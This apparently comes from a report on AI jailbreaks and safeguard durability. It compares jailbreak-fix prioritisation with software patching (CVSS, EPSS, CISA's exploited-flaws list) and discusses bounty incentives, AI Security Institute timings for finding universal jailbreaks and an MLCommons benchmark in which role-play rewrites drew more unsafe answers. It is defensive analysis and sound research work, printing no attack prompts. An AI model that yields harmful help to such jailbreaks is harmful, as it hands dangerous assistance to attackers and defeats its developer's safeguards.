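Criminals use jailbreaks, but that doesn't show that publishing jailbreaks led them to do it. Timing alone can be misleading. The hackers who took up the Windows shortcut trick soon after its publication could have learned it from groups already using it.

Published techniques can clearly help attackers. But when FAR.AI combined public techniques, it found universal jailbreaks for only two of four leading models, although all four developers could have read about the techniques. This suggests that the danger from publication depends heavily on whether a developer uses the published information to improve its safeguards. The models and their safeguards also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

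Developers of hosted models could get better evidence of the effect of publication from their own records. Suppose 20 accounts a day use a technique before someone publishes it, and 300 a day use it afterwards. Over the same period, use of a similar but unpublished technique rises from 20 accounts a day to 60, perhaps because a new model has attracted more users. If use of the two techniques would have grown equally without publication, then publication added about 240 accounts a day (280 − 40).

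Many of those 240 people would be researchers, journalists or curious users. If 5% were seeking seriously harmful help, publication would have added 12 dangerous accounts a day. The developer would need to check how many of them got a useful answer and how many had switched from another jailbreak. Switching raises the count for the published technique without increasing total misuse, so the developer should count successful harmful requests by any method.

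## What defenders fix first and how long safeguards hold

Records of misuse would also help a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first, since a safety team can train and test only a few repairs at a time. Organisations that run ordinary software also have to choose which patches to apply first, and researchers can check those choices against records of real attacks.

### Too many flaws to repair

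Most published software flaws never lead to a known attack. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) found evidence that attackers had used 13,807 of the 237,687 flaws on the CVE list, or about 6%. Half of those flaws were each used against no more than 0.02% of the organisations in the data, and fewer than 5% were each used against more than a tenth of the organisations.

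*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a lower figure, 1.4%, but it measures something different. It compares the 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 with the number of flaws published in that period. Some of the 495 were older flaws, and attackers will probably start using some of the new ones later. The number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous half-year, but the number of newly exploited ones grew by only 10%, so defenders have a much longer list to work through, with only slightly more flaws on it that attackers use. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, or 1.3%, so these flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others.

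Organisations are falling behind even on flaws they know attackers are using. CISA lists these publicly in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. In its yearly study of data breaches, Verizon examined more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation in Verizon's study had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before.

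The proportion is probably lower for flaws in general. Splunk's *What is EPSS?* cites research that puts it between 5% and 20%. The backlog matters because attackers now get into networks more often by exploiting flaws than by using stolen passwords. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that this is the first time in the study's 19 years that stolen passwords have not been the most common way in.

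### Severity and likelihood

A common rule is to repair every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more. But CVSS was meant to measure how bad an attack would be, not to predict whether anyone will attempt one. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on records of past attacks and on clues such as published code that exploits the flaw. They update the scores daily and can later compare each prediction with what attackers did.

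Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, compared the two methods by choosing an EPSS threshold that caught about as many exploited flaws as the CVSS rule. His percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 published flaws:

| Rule | Flaws to repair | Repaired flaws that attackers used within 30 days | Share of all the flaws used in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 507 | About 30 | 75% |
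| EPSS, version 4 | About 60 | About 28 | Roughly the same |

An organisation that used EPSS would get nearly the same protection from about an eighth of the work. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports a similar saving for an earlier version. Jacobs created EPSS, and the company that maintains it sells related services, so these aren't independent tests. But the scores are public, so outsiders with their own records of attacks could check them. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that EPSS improved further in June 2026, from 0.514 to 0.633 on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

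CISA's list is a simpler guide, because it includes only flaws that somebody has already attacked. Fixing listed flaws therefore wastes little effort, but the list omits most exploited flaws. When the Cyentia Institute checked, the list had 1,117 flaws. The institute had its own evidence of attacks on 705 of them, which were only about 5% of the exploited flaws it knew about. It had no record of attacks on the other 412, which shows that even a large network of sensors misses some attacks.

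A severe flaw can be unlikely to be exploited. Fluid Attacks, a security company, gives the example of a flaw in vm2, a tool for running untrusted code in isolation. The flaw had the maximum CVSS severity score of 10, but in November 2026 its EPSS estimated chance of being exploited within 30 days was 1.04%.

Ranking by likelihood alone can also go wrong. Suppose a team has time to repair two of these five flaws this month:

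| Flaw | Severity score | Chance of an attack this month | Loss from an attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 1% | $10,000,000 | $100,000 |
| B | 9.1 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| C | 7.5 | 40% | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| D | 6.5 | 30% | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| E | 5.0 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |

A team that prioritizes by severity repairs A and B, which prevents an average of 0.03 attacks. A team that prioritizes by likelihood repairs C and D and prevents 0.7 attacks, more than 20 times as many. But the two teams save similar amounts of money, $120,000 and $110,000, because an attack on A would be very expensive. The best choice is to multiply likelihood by loss and repair A and C, which saves $180,000.

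The team needs its own estimates to do this. EPSS gives the chance that someone somewhere in the world will attack a flaw, and a particular organisation's chance of being attacked through that flaw is usually much lower. Only the organisation can estimate what an attack would cost it.

US federal agencies now have to consider both likelihood and damage when they decide which flaws to repair first. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered them to repair the riskiest flaws quickly and allowed them to put off the rest. An agency asks whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total control. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. Other deadlines run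 up to 60 days, and some repairs can wait until the next major upgrade. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency can change the deadline by taking a system off the internet, which lets it reduce the danger before it has a repair.

### What a ranking of jailbreaks would need

To rank classes of jailbreak by expected harm, a developer needs to know how many people use each class for harmful purposes, how often they succeed and how much harm each success can do. It also needs to know how many would switch to another method after a fix. Suppose people successfully use one class for harm 400 times a month, but 90% of that use would move to other jailbreaks if the developer blocked it. Another class has 100 successful harmful uses a month, of which 20% would move. Fixing the first class would prevent 40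 harmful uses a month and fixing the second would prevent 80, so a developer that ranked the classes by use alone would start with the wrong one.

The developer must then weigh the harm each repair prevents against the harmless requests it would block.

Little of this is public. Developers have published draft severity scales, and researchers have published estimates of what it costs to find a jailbreak. But developers don't routinely publish how many accounts use each class of jailbreak, how often those accounts get harmful help, how many harmless requests each fix blocks, or whether a class works again on the next model. They may have much of this in their own records.

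EPSS relies on network monitoring companies and makers of security products, rather than the software vendors, to report attempts to exploit flaws. Only the developer can see how people jailbreak a hosted model, so an equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would need developers to share their counts of jailbreaks. They could do this without publishing prompts or conversations.

Companies would also need common names for the classes of jailbreak. The classification in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) could help. It sorts single-prompt jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms, assigning each to the mechanism that contributes most to its success. Companies would still disagree about jailbreaks that combine several mechanisms, but they could at least compare approximate counts.

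Past use is a poor guide to the rarest and worst harms. A model trained on records of misuse might estimate that a biological weapons jailbreak has almost no chance of leading to an attack, because the records would contain few or no examples. A developer who trusted that estimate could wrongly leave the jailbreak unfixed. For this kind of jailbreak, developers have to rely on expert judgment about how bad the outcome could be, even though nobody can estimate its probability well.

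### How rewards and tests direct effort

Bounties affect which weaknesses people look for. Suppose a skilled tester who spends a week looking for a universal biology jailbreak has a 5% chance of finding one and earning $50,000. That week earns $2,500 on average. The same week spent on cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 would earn nothing, because Anthropic's programme for them is unpaid. Some testers may still choose the cyber work out of interest or for the reputation, but the paid programme will probably attract more effort over time.

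A developer may want the best testers to concentrate on the most dangerous subject, but it would be wrong to treat the resulting lack of reports about other subjects as evidence that they are safe. If testers file ten reports after 1,000 hours on one subject and one report after 20 hours on another, the second subject doesn't necessarily have fewer weaknesses, since testers found them there at five times the rate.

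Safeguards have improved unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes large differences in safeguard strength within a single model to companies' investment in protecting against a subset of harmful requests. A model can look robust in its developer's safety report and still give toxic answers that users post soon after its release. Bounties probably reinforce this pattern but may not be its main cause. Companies choose what to pay for, so the bounties and the stronger safeguards could both result from an earlier decision to prioritize biological risks.

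Paying for reports also does little good if nobody has time to act on them. The Center for Internet Security blames backlogs for the closure of HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty and the bounty for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. A developer that paid for reports of all jailbreaks without hiring more engineers could face the same problem.

Public tests can also skew what developers fix. If testers publish their prompts, a developer can train a model to refuse those prompts and improve its score without making the model harder to jailbreak in other ways. Maple and colleagues keep their prompts private partly for this reason. A public challenge with a fixed set of forbidden questions carries the same risk, since a developer can protect those questions especially well. Keeping prompts private reduces the temptation, but outsiders then have to trust the testers or rely on auditors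 who can see the prompts.

### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The best-known measurements of how safeguards have improved come from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its testers act as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. In early tests, basic attacks on four models got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the testers made five attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

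The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique to the first system. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

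The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That wording makes the result sound more general than it is. The institute compared two unnamed systems, which may have come from different companies. The ratio also depends heavily on the first developer's failure to block a technique that was already public. If that developer had blocked it, the expert might have needed hours to find another, and the ratio would have been much smaller.

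Still, an unskilled attacker could no longer copy a known technique and expect it to work, which is an important improvement. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak.

Other results in the report show that how hard a system is to jailbreak depends heavily on its developer. Some recent systems failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* similarly says that jailbreaking the latest models takes from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company. The UK AI Security Institute also found that jailbreaks in the same model were often much easier to find for other subjects than for biology. Some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

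Developers can't count on a more capable model being harder to jailbreak. The institute used attacks from a public competition to compare models' resistance to jailbreaks with their scores on difficult science questions. Differences in those scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort and money that companies put into them.

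Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the difficulty of finding another jailbreak may depend more on computing power and the number of attempts the developer allows than on an expert's time. FAR.AI's later test, which measured cost in dollars, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That is consistent with further improvement in safeguards, but the two organisations used different methods, so their results don't form a single trend.

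### Retesting known jailbreaks

To track persistent classes of jailbreak, testers also need to try the same techniques on successive models, since finding a new jailbreak in each one doesn't show whether the old ones still work. Experience with software suggests this is worth doing, because attackers keep using old methods for as long as they work. In the Cyentia Institute's data, 38% of observed attempts targeted flaws that had been public for more than ten years.

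The benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, could eventually provide this evidence. Maple and colleagues start with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 subjects such as violent crime, weapons and privacy. They put each request to a model directly and then rewrite it using known jailbreak techniques. The difference is the "resilience gap":

resilience gap = share of safe answers to direct requests − share of safe answers to jailbreaks.

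The October 2026 results cover eight open-weight models and 11 jailbreak techniques. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of direct requests and 18.65% of jailbreak attempts. Role-play was among the most effective techniques, although developers have known about it since the first months of ChatGPT.

The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If the overall average of 7.57 points gives each model equal weight, the gap for the five larger ones must have averaged about zero, since all eight gaps add up to about 61 points and those of the smaller models add up to about 63. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to direct requests.

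Maple and colleagues don't assume that these three models are robust. A model may fail to understand a rewritten request, or it may refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak. A model that refuses because of style might also refuse harmless requests written the same way, and an attacker might get around it by changing the style. The automatic graders also tended to classify safe answers as unsafe, which may have contributed.

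These are the benchmark's first complete results, so they don't yet show whether any class is becoming less effective. They also don't cover the leading hosted models, jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation, or agents that use tools. The next version will include more techniques and better grading, which should make it more accurate but could make its results impossible to compare with these. To show a trend, the testers would have to run the old techniques on new models and grade all the answers the same way.

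### Three meanings of durability

People who call a safeguard durable may mean that it takes a long time to break, that each new break takes a lot of work to find, or that it still prevents harm after someone breaks it. A safeguard can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

How long a safeguard holds depends on its strength and on how many people are trying to break it. Suppose a jailbreak takes an average of 700 hours to find. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than four months, but a hundred people who divided the work perfectly would need only seven hours. A popular model may therefore fail sooner than an obscure one with weaker safeguards. The time also depends on what counts as a break. Fable 5's safeguards lasted at most three days if Amazon's narrow jailbreak counts, but probably much longer if only a universal jailbreak does.

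The effort needed to find each new jailbreak is a better measure for persistent classes, because it shows how hard attackers must work after a repair. The institute's seven-hour figure covers one jailbreak of one system. Having the developer repair that jailbreak and the same expert try again would be more informative. If the next one took 20 minutes, the repair was probably only an instance fix, but if it took 20 hours, the repair had probably reached much of the class. Only the person who finds a jailbreak has to put in this effort, because anyone who receives a copy can use it with almost none until the developer blocks it.

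Once a safeguard is broken, the harm it still prevents depends on how much help the attacker gets and for how long. The evidence conflicts on how much help a jailbroken model gives. In Anthropic's tests, two classes of attack made the model much worse at science questions. The UK AI Security Institute found that its universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The difference may come from the testers' aims, since the institute kept working until it had a strong jailbreak. Monitoring can still reduce the harm if the developer closes the account before the attacker has everything they need.

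A safeguard that only delays attackers can still be useful. The institute calls the time between when people learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can get it an "adaptation buffer". It cites estimates that open models, whose safeguards users can remove, were between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. If an open model will offer the same capability in six months, a closed model's safeguard can delay attackers by six months at most, even if nobody breaks it. If somebody breaks it after one month and shares the method, attackers get the capability five months before the open model offers it. The delay helps only if defenders use it, for example to repair software that the capability would help people attack.

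### Customers who build their own protections

Businesses that build products on a model can add their own filters or limit what the product can do. How much of this they need depends on how the developer responds to a jailbreak. The software studies didn't test this directly, so the comparison below is an inference.

| Developer's response | What the customer still has to deal with | Likely mistake |
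|---|---|---|
| Instance fix | Reworded versions of the same jailbreak | Removing its own protections because the developer announced a fix |
| Class fix | Other classes, and possibly more false positives | Failing to test whether its product still works properly |
| Declared refusal to fix | The whole class | Assuming that somebody else will deal with it |

An instance fix protects every customer at once, but it may not last. A class fix gives customers the most protection and the least work, unless it blocks requests that their products depend on. If it does, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws, for example, might have to change its product or switch to another model.

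When a developer says it won't fix a jailbreak, its customers at least know that they need to act, but many won't. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, even though CISA, a government agency, had warned that attackers were using them. Designing a protection against a class of jailbreaks is usually harder than installing a patch, so the proportion of customers who manage it could be even lower.

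Suppose an instance fix stops half of the attacks on all customers. If the developer instead leaves the jailbreak unfixed and 30% of customers respond by building protections that stop 90% of attacks, those protections stop 27% of attacks overall (0.3 × 0.9), assuming attackers target all customers equally. The instance fix is better at first, but if attackers reword the jailbreak and the fix soon stops only 10% of attacks, customers would have been safer if the developer had left it unfixed. The developer can avoid this choice by making the instance fix and telling customers that the rest of the class still works.

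Customers also have to decide which of their products to protect first. They could adapt the questions in CISA's order by asking whether strangers can use the product, whether people are already using the jailbreak, whether an attacker could automate it, and what an attacker could make the product do. An assistant that answers the public and can issue refunds would come before one that only summarises documents for staff. Customers can answer most of these questions, but usually only the developer knows whether people are already using the jailbreak.
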